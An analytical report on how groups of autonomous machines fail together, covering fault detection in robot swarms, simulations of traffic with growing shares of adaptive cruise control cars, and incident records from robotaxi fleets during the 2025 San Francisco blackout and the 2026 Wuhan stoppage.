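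Failures most affected the robots that needed a chain. When two robots in a swarm of ten failed, the typical healthy robot ended up with no items, but a swarm of 20 had enough spare links to keep working. Extra robots therefore helped here, although they did harm in the beacon model. Each figure is the median of only ten runs, so a difference of one or two items means little, but the drop from four to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

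A single robot can block others more easily in a narrower space. In *Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe and Millard (2023) simulated five robots digging a tunnel 80 centimetres wide. Until they left to recharge, robots with worn digging tools kept the others from reaching the soil.

### Detecting and repairing faults

Defenders of swarms can reply that a swarm could find and repair its own faulty robots. Both Winfield studies recommend this and compare it to an immune response. The robots need to monitor one another because a faulty robot may be unable to recognise its own fault.

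O'Keeffe and colleagues simulated such a system on the beacon task. Each robot records six yes-or-no features of its own behaviour, such as whether it is moving, and its neighbours record the same features from outside. If the two records keep differing, a neighbour drives up and runs a series of tests on the robot, such as having it spin on each wheel and drive in a straight line. The first test it fails identifies the fault, and the simulation then replaces the part. The swarm also stores the pattern, so it can often skip the tests next time.

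Diagnosing and repairing faults greatly improved the swarm's progress in most cases when one to five of its ten robots were faulty. Only about 3 to 5 percent of the attempts to diagnose a fault from stored patterns failed. But the repair is hypothetical. The researchers acknowledge that no swarm robot they know of can replace another's motor in the field. Each diagnosis also takes two robots away from the task. One fault needed no repair. Robots that could sense only what lay ahead often made the swarm faster than a healthy one, because they did not turn back toward the group behind them and the others followed.

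Repair can also drain the robots that provide it. Timmis and colleagues let healthy robots share energy with robots whose batteries had run low. When only the nearest robot donated, half the swarm was close to empty by the end of the run. When three robots donated to each faulty one, they got in one another's way. Neither method brought the swarm to the beacon once three robots had failed. A third method succeeded even when five of the ten robots failed. It recruited only as many donors as the faulty robot needed, while the remaining robots treated the donors and the faulty robot as a single obstacle and kept moving. This too was a simulation, and it assumed that robots can dock and transfer energy.

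Switching off a faulty robot is much easier and prevents anchoring, but it leaves an obstacle. In the foraging simulations of *Anticipating Degradation*, new robots replaced those the system had shut down, and the disabled robots eventually blocked the corridors completely. They piled up even in the open arena. Working robots spend longer near an obstacle because they have to drive round it, so they are more likely to fail there and enlarge it.

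The paper proposes sending worn robots back to the base before they fail, instead of shutting them down. With the same fault detector, swarms that did this collected at least 64 percent more items in every comparison except one, in which the swarm was too small for its navigation chain. Most of the advantage disappeared when the simulation shut robots down at the best possible moment instead of at the detector's alarm, because the alarm came earlier than a shutdown requires.

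### False alarms

Any such scheme depends on telling faulty robots from healthy ones. *Bugs with Features* (2025) presents a method for doing this in swarms that rely on vision. In a swarm of 40 robots with no faults, each robot misclassified an average of one to two neighbours as faulty.

False alarms matter most when real faults are rare. Suppose 1 percent of robots are faulty, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 2 percent of the healthy ones. Among 1,000 robots, it would raise about 30 alarms, about 20 of them false. If each alarm shuts a robot down, the detector would shut down about twice as many healthy robots as faulty ones.

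Gradual wear makes the choice harder, since no clear line separates a healthy robot from a faulty one. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated a detector that looks for behaviour that is unusual within the swarm. It was meant to flag a robot when its motors had declined to 75 percent of full condition, but typically did so only at 60 percent or below. Attempts to make it react sooner produced many false alarms. Even so, the swarm collected 70 to 97 percent as much as it did with ideal detection.

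A more basic weakness of comparing each robot with the majority is that the majority can be faulty. When six or more of the ten robots wore out together, the detector treated worn behaviour as normal, so it missed some worn robots and began to flag healthy ones. Dust, cold or a shared design flaw could degrade most of a real swarm at once in the same way. The detector would then need some record of healthy behaviour from outside the group.

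Intermittent faults may disappear before anyone finds them. To detect them, Oğuz and colleagues have robots compare the same position data received by two routes, and switch routes when the versions disagree. The researchers report few false alarms in formations of 20 robots, but their method assumes that the formation's leader has no faults.

### Measuring robustness and fault tolerance separately

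*Swarm Performance Indicators* gives separate formulas for "robust" and "fault-tolerant", which researchers often use interchangeably. Let P0 be the performance of N healthy robots, PF the performance when m of them have a particular fault, and PS the performance of the swarm without those m robots.

robustness = (PF − P0) / P0 + m/N

fault tolerance = (PF − PS) / P0

A swarm is robust if its robustness score is above zero, meaning that it loses a smaller share of its performance than of its robots. A second score measures whether the swarm is fault-tolerant, meaning that it performs better with the faulty robots present than without them.

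The paper's example is a simulated warehouse in which 25 robots deliver requested items in a fixed order. Without faults, they deliver 39 items in 500 seconds.

| Fault | Faulty robots | Items delivered | Items if those robots are absent | Robustness | Fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot communicate | 3 | 40 | 36 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Always signals that it is in the delivery area | 3 | 35 | 36 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
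| Cannot deliver items | 1 | 39 | 39 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Cannot deliver items | 2 | 15 | 35 | −0.54 | −0.51 |

A swarm that includes three robots with false signals is robust but not fault-tolerant, since it would do slightly better without them. However, this result depends on a difference of one item and is probably noise, because 22 healthy robots also delivered one item more than 23 did. The last row of the table shows a much clearer effect. A faulty robot stops all later deliveries if it holds the next requested item and cannot deliver it. Unlike the deadlocks between healthy robots, this standstill begins with a fault. One robot with this fault did no measurable damage, but two reduced the swarm's output by more than 60 percent, so a test with a single faulty robot would have missed the problem.

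The same formula can be applied to the beacon trials if performance is measured as the share of runs in which the swarm got clear. Robustness is then +0.2 when two of the ten robots are completely dead and −0.2 when two have dead motors, so the sign of the score depends on the type of fault. The scores leave out delay, a limit that *Swarm Performance Indicators* acknowledges. With one dead motor drive, the swarm scores +0.1 because it always got clear, although it took more than two and a half times as long as the baseline.

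## Traffic simulations with growing shares of automated vehicles

Researchers have to simulate traffic in which a fifth, half or all of the cars use adaptive cruise control (ACC). A whole robot swarm fits in a laboratory, but no experiment can fill a motorway with automated cars. Even the trial on Interstate 24 put only 100 controlled cars among many thousands of others.

### How a traffic simulation works

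Every simulated car follows a rule that sets its acceleration from its own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front. A common choice is the intelligent driver model:

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v0)^4 − (g*/g)²)

g* = g0 + T·v + v·(v − u) / (2·√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, u the speed of the car ahead, g the actual gap and g* the gap the driver wants at that moment. The constants are the speed on an empty road (v0), the maximum acceleration (a), a comfortable deceleration (b), the time gap (T) and the gap at standstill (g0).

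With the highway values from *Suppressing secondary shock waves in jam-absorption driving via string-stable support vehicles* (Suzuki, Tokumitsu and Nishi, 2025), a car travelling at 22 m/s settles 26.7 metres behind the car ahead. If the car ahead is suddenly 2 m/s slower, the desired gap jumps to 42 metres and the follower brakes at 1.7 m/s². The simulation applies this braking for a tenth of a second, moves every car and recalculates. In a line of 2,000 such cars, one brief stop by the first car grows into a wave that travels back through the traffic, even though the model has no rule for waves.

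Researchers add automated cars to a simulation by giving some of the cars a different rule or different constants. They also choose the order of the two kinds of car, which matters because amplification builds up over consecutive cars. If the order is random, the chance that five given cars in a row are all automated is 0.03 percent when 20 percent of cars are automated, 3 percent at 50 percent and 33 percent at 80 percent. Problems that require several automated cars in a row can therefore go unnoticed at low shares.

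### Early studies with ideal controllers

Most early simulations predicted that automated vehicles would improve traffic. In *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*, Kesting, Treiber and colleagues found that even a small share of ACC cars drastically reduced congestion. In *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies*, Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2009) found that each additional 1 percent of ACC cars increased capacity by about 0.3 percent "with a suitable strategy".

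That condition matters because many of these studies simulated controllers that researchers had designed to help traffic. Their results show what automation could achieve but do not predict the effect of cars on sale. Suzuki and colleagues list three examples. One limited congestion at a bottleneck by giving 25 percent of cars an ACC that adjusted itself to the traffic. Another reduced travel times by advising at most 10 percent of cars by radio to leave larger gaps, and a third dissolved a wave with 5 percent of cars under coordinated control.

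Some of the promised gains follow arithmetically from the assumed gap between cars. In *Effect of Adaptive and Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control on Throughput*, Askari and Farias (2017) assume that automation can cut the time between successive cars to a half or a third, which by definition doubles or triples motorway capacity. They note that this would not help a city whose bottlenecks are its junctions.

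### Measurements from cars on sale

Goodall and Lan (2020), in *Car-following Characteristics of Adaptive Cruise Control from Empirical Data*, wrote that few models of automated driving were still based on measurements in real traffic. The best-known challenge to the early optimism comes from an experiment on a track rather than in real traffic. For *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) drove ten cars of seven brands in a line in Hungary, at 30 to 60 km/h. They chose not to fit a model, to avoid adding its errors to their results.

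At the shortest gap setting, steady flow was about 2,000 cars an hour, roughly the same as with human drivers. The gain from short gaps was lost after a disturbance. In one comparison, after the leader slowed from 40 to 20 km/h, flow was lower during the recovery than during the slowdown, by 407 cars an hour at the shortest setting, 106 at the medium one and 4 at the longest. The longest setting damped disturbances on the flat track but carried the fewest cars.

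On a hilly, winding course, the road itself started the waves. In one short-gap run, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10. Ciuffo and colleagues also had people drive this course, a comparison missing from the experiments described earlier. With ACC at its shortest setting, the five following cars used on average 24 to 29 percent more energy than the leader, compared with 11 to 17 percent more with human drivers. The drivers had an advantage because the team warned them by radio of possible dangers ahead.

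One car, a 2019 Toyota RAV4, seemed to damp disturbances at every setting. If further tests confirm this, it would be a string-stable production car, which the earlier experiments did not find. Ciuffo and colleagues caution that its place in the line may explain the result.

### Simulations built from recorded driving

In *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) took the constants for human drivers and automated vehicles from recordings, which cover production cars on ACC and driverless vehicles. They cut the recordings into more than ten million four-second segments and fitted the intelligent driver model to each. They then trained a statistical model to supply plausible constants for a given traffic state and pair of leading and following vehicles, since people may follow an automated car differently from a human-driven one.

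The effect of adding automated vehicles depended on speed. At 10 m/s, they kept longer time gaps than human drivers, so fully automated traffic had a lower flow than fully human traffic. At 20 and 30 m/s, they kept shorter gaps, and flow rose with their share. On a simulated ring road, high shares raised the maximum flow at these two speed settings, but flow fell more sharply once the road became too crowded. In congestion, fully automated traffic had the lowest flow of all the mixtures shown.

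Stop-and-go waves also depended on how the vehicles were grouped. Lyu and colleagues set the chance that an automated vehicle follows another one at

P + O·(1 − P)

where P is the automated share and O the degree of clustering. With P = 0.5, the chance is 50 percent for random mixing and 80 percent for O = 0.6. That raises the chance of five automated vehicles in a row from 3 to 20 percent without changing their share. In the worst mixtures, which had many automated vehicles in clusters, the most unstable 5 percent of simulated lines of 100 vehicles amplified a disturbance by about 3.5 times or more at 10 m/s. The corresponding figure was about 1.4 at 20 m/s and less than 1.05 at 30 m/s.

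The amplified oscillations were slow, with cycles of about a minute or longer at 10 m/s and typically ten minutes or longer at 20 m/s. A weakness of the method is that the strength of these slow waves is an extrapolation. The constants come from four-second segments, and the longest checks of simulated against recorded driving lasted 40 seconds. Lyu and colleagues also acknowledge that the shorter gaps at high speed may partly reflect the motorways where those recordings were made.

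Other recent simulations look more favourable. In *Stochastic and Dynamic Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic* (2026), a measure of traffic oscillation fell by 19 percent as the automated share rose from zero to 100 percent, with the automated vehicles at the front of the line. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026) reports 7.5 percent more capacity when all cars use a controller trained by trial and error, but little gain until nearly all of them do.

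### Identical software and varied drivers

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, argue that variation in human driving stabilises traffic and that identical software removes this effect. They used recordings of 25 people driving in single file on a straight highway in Hefei, China. For each of four runs, they kept the leader's recorded speeds and replaced the 24 followers with simulated adaptive cruise control (ACC) cars, all using the same constants from Gunter and colleagues.

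| Run | Speed variation (standard deviation), human → ACC | Time below 5 km/h, human → ACC | Fuel per 100 km, human → ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5.9 → 31.4 km/h | 0.3% → 35.5% | 6.1 → 28.5 litres |
| Mild disturbance | 11.6 → 35.1 km/h | 8.6% → 40.5% | 6.3 → 31.1 litres |
| Strong disturbance | 26.8 → 47.3 km/h | 15.2% → 36.0% | 7.4 → 32.0 litres |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 7.2 → 18.5 km/h | 10.2% → 43.8% | 8.2 → 22.1 litres |

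To explain the difference, the study analysed 109 test-track runs by 11 drivers. Most time gaps clustered around a typical value, with a tail of occasional longer ones. The average length of the tail varied with speed as e^(B·v)/(A·v), where A and B are fitted constants, and was shortest at v = 1/B, about 24 km/h. Above that speed, cautious drivers leave disproportionately more room, which lets them absorb a slowdown without braking as hard. Recordings of 22 production ACC systems showed no such change, because their following distances grew nearly in proportion to speed.

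The size of the simulated effect is hard to believe. The program capped commanded acceleration at 3 m/s² in either direction, yet the root-mean-square acceleration in the strong-disturbance run was 8.5 m/s², about as hard as emergency braking. Zhou and colleagues attribute the excess to hard braking in stop-and-go traffic. Three of the four runs also averaged below 30 km/h, whereas Gunter and colleagues had measured their cars mostly at motorway speeds. The simulated increase in energy use was between 170 and 400 percent. In the Hungarian tests, which used much shorter lines of cars, real ACC cars at the shortest setting used only about 11 to 13 percent more energy than the human-driven ones, if the leaders used equal amounts.

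The comparison also changes two things at once, because the simulated cars are identical and each amplifies disturbances. A run with a different ACC setting in each car would have separated the two effects. Other evidence suggests that variety alone does not prevent amplification, since the ten cars in Hungary were all different models and still amplified slowdowns. Setting one or two of them to the longest gap cut the line's total energy use by 6 to 10 percent, probably because those cars damped the waves.

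Identical software can still make matters worse, because identical cars amplify the same frequency most. If 20 followers each amplify an oscillation by a factor of 1.28, together they enlarge it about 140 times, until they reach the limits of their brakes and engines. If half of them come from another maker and amplify it by only 1.1, it grows about 31 times. Variety reduces the growth in this example, but a car that damps the oscillation would reduce it more. Uniformity also has an advantage, since one software update could correct every car. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the lesson about uniformity may extend to large groups of interacting AI systems, but they did not test such groups.

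### How few controlled cars are enough

In an experiment, Stern and colleagues used a single controlled car to smooth the flow of about twenty human-driven cars. In *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) calculate the minimum number of controlled cars needed to stabilize traffic on simulated ring roads. They check whether any disturbance grows on a ring with a given number of cars. The usual test is stricter because it requires the combined amplification of all the cars to be at most 1 at every frequency, while only certain waves fit on a finite ring.

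| Human drivers | Controlled cars, usual test | Controlled cars, direct check |
|---|---|---|
| 24, identical | 5 | 4 (14% of all cars) |
| 24, constants varying by up to 15% | 6 | 5 (17%) |
| 12, constants varying by up to 5% | 3 | 1 (8%) |

Here, varied drivers needed one more controlled car than identical ones, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues' argument would suggest. But this result comes from a single random set of drivers, and each driver's variation is fixed, while Zhou and colleagues stress how people adapt to speed.

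Controlling only the minimum number of cars leaves little margin. With one controlled car instead of three, the modeled traffic was 92 percent closer to instability by one measure, and deviations in position were 28 percent larger. The method also applies only to small disturbances.

The minimum share of controlled cars depends heavily on how the human drivers are modeled. The cruise-control condition derived earlier requires a score of at least 2. The modeled drivers score 1.53, while the 2018 production cars scored at most 0.89. The drivers' highest amplification factor is only 1.02, so replacing them with ordinary ACC cars would give the controlled cars much more amplification to offset. At the frequency where the 2018 sedan's factor is 1.28, the controlled car in the first row has a factor of 0.96, so it would take six such cars to offset one sedan. A share large enough to stabilize traffic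 with today's drivers may therefore be far too small once many of them have switched to ACC.

Suzuki and colleagues needed only six controlled cars among 2,000, but for a narrower task. One car slows before it reaches a wave, so no more cars join the wave and it dissolves. The other five follow at intervals and lengthen their time gaps to keep a second wave from forming. Adding these five cars reduced fuel use and near-collisions compared with using the first car alone, but it increased total travel time by 49 hours, or about a minute and a half per car. In their simulation, they assumed exact knowledge of the wave and no delays.

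### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what researchers put into the models.

| Study | Automated cars | Human drivers | Sensor delay | Near-collisions measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One fitted production ACC | Recorded | Yes | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | Fitted to recordings | Fitted to recordings | No | No |
| Bahavarnia and Taha | Optimised for stability | Assumed | No | No |
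| Suzuki and colleagues | Designed to absorb a wave | Assumed, all identical | No | Yes |

Changing the gap setting alone can reverse a result, as the Hungarian flat-track tests showed. The earlier theory also showed that sensor delay can make an otherwise stable design unstable.

None of the four studies includes lane changes, which can undo the benefit of a long gap. Simulating them also requires a car-following rule that reacts realistically when a car cuts in. If a car cuts in at the same speed and leaves a gap of 9 metres, a car controlled by the intelligent driver model with the values above brakes at 6.3 m/s², almost an emergency stop, although the gap is not shrinking. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing revised the model partly because of such unrealistic reactions.

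People also adapt, so the real share of automated driving may change with the traffic. *Empirical Longitudinal Driving Behaviour in case of Authority Transitions* cites field tests in which drivers seemed to prefer switching ACC off in dense traffic and before changing lanes, whereas a simulation with a fixed share assumes that it stays on in those conditions. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, reports that the share of automated trucks influences the car-following margins that human drivers keep.

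Safety results depend on the measure. The intelligent driver model brakes without limit as the gap approaches zero, so a count of simulated crashes reveals little. Researchers often use the time to collision instead:

time to collision = gap / (follower's speed − leader's speed)

Time-to-collision thresholds for danger range from 1.5 to 4 seconds. In the Hungarian tests on the hilly course, the last cars often fell below 4 seconds and sometimes below 1.5. But two cars 5 metres apart at 25 m/s count as safe by this measure if their speeds are equal. Smoother traffic with very short gaps could therefore score well and still leave no room for an emergency stop. The two simulations based on measured ACC or automated driving did not count near-collisions, so it is still largely unknown how these change as the share of ordinary ACC cars rises.

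### Simulation as evidence for certification

A certifier would first need the simulation's constants to be measured from the car model and software version under review, at every gap setting and over the full range of speeds. The simulation should then predict the result of a test that nobody used to fit it, preferably one with a longer line of cars. Gunter and colleagues' model failed such a test, and its error was dangerous because it understated how much the last car in the platoon would slow.

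A simulation can model single cars fairly accurately and still get traffic wrong, because small errors multiply from car to car. If a car's true amplification factor is 1.02 and the model's is 1.00, the model misses that a disturbance grows 2.7 times over 50 cars. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) aims for accuracy in both individual vehicles and traffic flow. The simulated human drivers should also be checked to confirm that they start to jam at the same density as the real drivers in Tadaki and colleagues' ring experiment.

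*Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025) notes that many simulations of traffic waves rely on ring roads, abstract road layouts or artificial traffic. It instead recreates waves recorded on Interstate 24 around one automated car. This can show how a car handles a real wave, but showing whether a fleet would make the wave larger would require many automated cars and surrounding traffic that responds to them.

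Certifiers should also ask for results across a range of automated-vehicle shares, degrees of clustering, delays and assumptions about drivers. If changing one assumption changes the verdict, they should measure that quantity next. They can also use the simulation to find the worst order of cars and gap settings for a line of ten, then reproduce them with real vehicles on a test track.

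## Records from deployed fleets

Companies now run hundreds of driverless taxis on public roads. Unlike the simulated cars in those traffic studies, these taxis sometimes have to ask a person for help. Evidence about their collective failures comes from company filings, city emergency service records and news reports, which differ greatly in quality.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and stays stopped until it gets an answer. According to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published the following week, these checks date from the company's early deployment and had worked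 in smaller outages.

Two documents allow a fairly close reconstruction of the day. One is Waymo's filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail, and the cars cross them without notable trouble | Waymo |
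| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers take longer | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
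| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

The public learned of the suspension a little after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025), and service resumed the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. That was most of the company's San Francisco fleet of about 1,000, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after over 96 percent of these the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, 63 of them according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, though some of those were parked out of the way of traffic.

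The total is a poor measure of how many cars were waiting for an answer, because it includes stops made for reasons other than dark traffic lights, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. But that vehicle may itself have been a Waymo car waiting for an answer, in which case the stop behind it was part of the same failure. The published figures do not count these stops separately.

The company also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, that would be at most about 23 stops for every 100 crossings. The real rate was lower, so the cars usually handled dark signals, but the minority that did not were enough to obstruct the streets.

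### Effects on emergency services

The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the incidents involved several cars, and a fifth involved emergency services. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams, delaying one of them by 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 pm they called its hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers received about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual that day. The crew of the delayed ambulance first had someone call the hotline at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 staff were still asking when a Waymo team would arrive.

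The hotline was thus a second overloaded service, and it had had problems before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes but got no effective response until the mayor texted the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Sam Cooper of Waymo conceded at a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had not performed well.

The car at the substation probably stopped for some reason other than overload. It was already blocking the way more than two and a half hours before requests surged, when Waymo says its cars were crossing dark traffic lights without notable trouble. Single cars had obstructed firefighters before, and they still do in normal conditions. In March 2026 a Waymo car stopped sideways during a U-turn in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer drove the car away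 within three minutes. The incident involved one car and no sign of a queue, so it was not a collective failure.

### How a queue for help forms

A car that asks for help waits only briefly as long as requests arrive more slowly than the staff can answer them. This can change abruptly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 remote assistants take two minutes over each request, so together they can answer 10 a minute. On a normal day, each of the fleet's 600 cars asks for help once every two hours, which produces about 5 requests a minute, and the assistants handle these easily. Then the traffic lights fail, and each moving car asks once every 40 minutes. The fleet now sends 15 requests a minute, and a queue starts to grow.

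It does not grow forever, because a waiting car sends no further requests. The queue levels off when the cars that are still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

(moving cars) / (40 minutes) = 10 per minute

This gives 400 moving cars, so the other 200 are standing still. At 10 answers a minute, a car at the back of the queue waits 20 minutes. The table shows how the result depends on the fleet and on the staff's speed.

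| Cars | Each moving car asks every | Time per answer | Cars standing still | Time until a car can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2 hours | 2 min | 10 | 2 min |
| 300 | 40 min | 2 min | 14 | 2 min |
| 600 | 40 min | 2 min | 200 | 20 min |
| 600 | 40 min | 4 min | 400 | 80 min |
| 1,200 | 40 min | 2 min | 800 | 80 min |

The assistants can handle up to 400 cars in a blackout, and each car the company adds beyond that leaves one more in the queue. In a fleet of 600, 200 cars are left standing. A rehearsal with half the fleet would not have revealed this problem, because the same assistants can cope with 300 cars.

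In the fourth row, each answer takes four minutes instead of two, as it may at a chaotic intersection. The number of standing cars doubles, but the wait quadruples.

These figures still don't account for stopped cars blocking other cars, some of which then request help too. Answering a trapped car's request doesn't help until the car in front of it has moved. Smith therefore suspected that poor prioritization of requests could cause "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage. For example, a system that answers requests in order of arrival might spend its time on cars that cannot move.

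The records contain no clear case of cars deadlocking the way collision-avoiding robots do. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes the nearest case, a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it sensed them. Because the standoff seems to have begun with a collision, it differs from a true deadlock, in which robots stop although nothing has gone wrong. It is also unclear whether the third car could have backed out.

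### Was it really a queue?

Waymo attributes its cars' problems during the blackout to overloaded assistants. Outsiders cannot fully check this because the number of requests, the number of assistants on duty and the waiting times are not public. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith considered two alternatives. The power cut might have disabled the mobile networks, so the assistants could not reach the cars, or the cars might have rejected every suggestion the assistants made.

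The published facts fit a queue better than a lost connection. Waymo reports that confirmations arrived late, and nearly all the stopped cars eventually drove on. Cars with no working connection could not have received confirmations at all. A lost connection would also have stopped the cars much sooner, but traffic lights had been dark for up to five hours before the requests became unmanageable. Philip Koopman, an outside expert on self-driving car safety, took a similar view, telling Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

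The cause of the sharp rise at 5 pm is less clear, and the filing contains no explanation. Trips and traffic may have increased because it was late afternoon just before Christmas, and darkness may have made the intersections harder to judge. The rise shows that whether a fleet copes with an outage depends on more than the outage's size.

### The capacity for remote assistance

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its fleet of more than 3,000 cars in six US cities, according to company figures in Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026). Half of the assistants work in Arizona or Michigan and half in the Philippines. A separate US team handles events such as collisions, towing and encounters with the police.

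This comes to about 43 cars per assistant, compared with 30 in the invented example. Whether the staff is large enough also depends on how often cars ask for help and how long the answers take. On a quiet day, 43 cars might keep an assistant busy for only a few minutes an hour. The ratio matters in a burst, when hundreds of cars in one city ask within the same hour. If all the cities share one pool of assistants, it can absorb a larger local burst than any single city's staff, but cars in other cities would then have to wait too.

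The fleet has also kept growing. Entrepreneur put it at nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas after July 2026. If Waymo still had 70 assistants, that would be about 57 cars for each. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many cars it had per remote operator or when it would increase its capacity.

### Waymo's fixes

Most of Waymo's changes reduce requests for remote assistance instead of adding staff. The company can now mark a region as blacked out and inform the cars there, so they can cross dark intersections without requesting assistance. According to Wang, Waymo product manager Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars would not need to contact remote assistance at any dark light during a regional outage.

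The example suggests that reducing blackouts is effective. A lasting queue forms among the 600 cars only if each car asks for help more than once an hour. Halving the blackout rate, so that each car asks every 80 minutes instead of every 40, would remove the queue without adding assistants.

The drawback is that cars now proceed without confirmation at intersections where they would previously have requested it. How much this reduces safety depends on how often the assistants used to tell a car to wait. If they almost always confirmed what the car already planned to do, the checks added delay but little safety. Waymo has not reported how often assistants told cars to wait in its accounts of the blackout.

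A second change is an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In December, about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension of service. In the invented fleet, about 150 cars would be stopped after 55 minutes but only about 45 after ten, so an early alert is valuable if somebody acts on it at once.

Even after the service is suspended, cars already on the streets still have to reach a depot or a parking place, and they may cross more dark intersections on the way. This is consistent with the city's peak in reports between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension, although people may also have been slow to report cars that had been standing there for a while.

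Waymo told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training, introduced a way to rank problems by urgency, and made sure a line is always open during large events. None of these changes had been through a comparable blackout when the company announced them.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 began without any visible disturbance in the city. At 8:57 pm, police started to receive reports of Apollo Go cars blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

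If the explanation cited earlier is right and the cars halted because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, this was a common-cause failure. More assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but in Wuhan they could have done little for cars they could not reach. Those cars needed to be able to leave the traffic lane using only their own sensors and computers.

A complete loss of the cloud connection should have stopped every car on the road. Caixin put the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars in late 2024, but the traffic officer cited by Reuters said at least 100 were affected. The difference could mean that only part of the fleet lost its connection, that most of the cars were parked at that hour, or that the officer's count was far too low, and the public record does not settle which.

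Passenger support may then have been overloaded. According to FintecDaily, one passenger told reporters that a message on the screen promised staff within five minutes. After waiting ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached a support agent within seconds and got out. The news portal 凤凰网科技 reports that the system cut off another passenger's emergency calls several times, and that customer service answered only after more than 20 attempts. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the doors could be opened, but that some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

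These accounts suggest that a common-cause failure flooded the company's help lines with calls. They are too few to show how many passengers had trouble, and nobody has published the number of calls.

Stopping in the lane after losing contact makes some sense for one car, which other drivers can go around, but a hundred cars doing so on main roads can block traffic. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) also suspected that a communication or software fault had triggered a "safe stop", and observed that the mechanism may not have accounted for the effect of a mass failure on traffic.

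Two days after the stoppage, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) notes that Chinese authorities meanwhile stopped authorising robotaxis for several months. Passengers could order cars again in some outer districts in August, but in late November 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) described the company as still running road tests in one district to prepare for a staged return to commercial service. Eight months after the stoppage, officials have not publicly explained it, although it is the best-known example of common-cause failure in a driverless fleet.

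### The Fourth of July jam

On 4 July 2026, large crowds came to watch fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end. No traffic lights had failed. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) quotes a letter from the mayor saying that the cars had trouble even before the fireworks began, and that by the end they were stopped in traffic lanes and blocking key streets. More than 30 of them occupied the event's only parking area for hours.

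The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off when the traffic cleared. Others had run out of battery while they waited, so they could not leave and crews had to tow them. Tow trucks are another scarce resource that a whole fleet may need at once, as happened in December, when operators spent hours removing Waymo cars.

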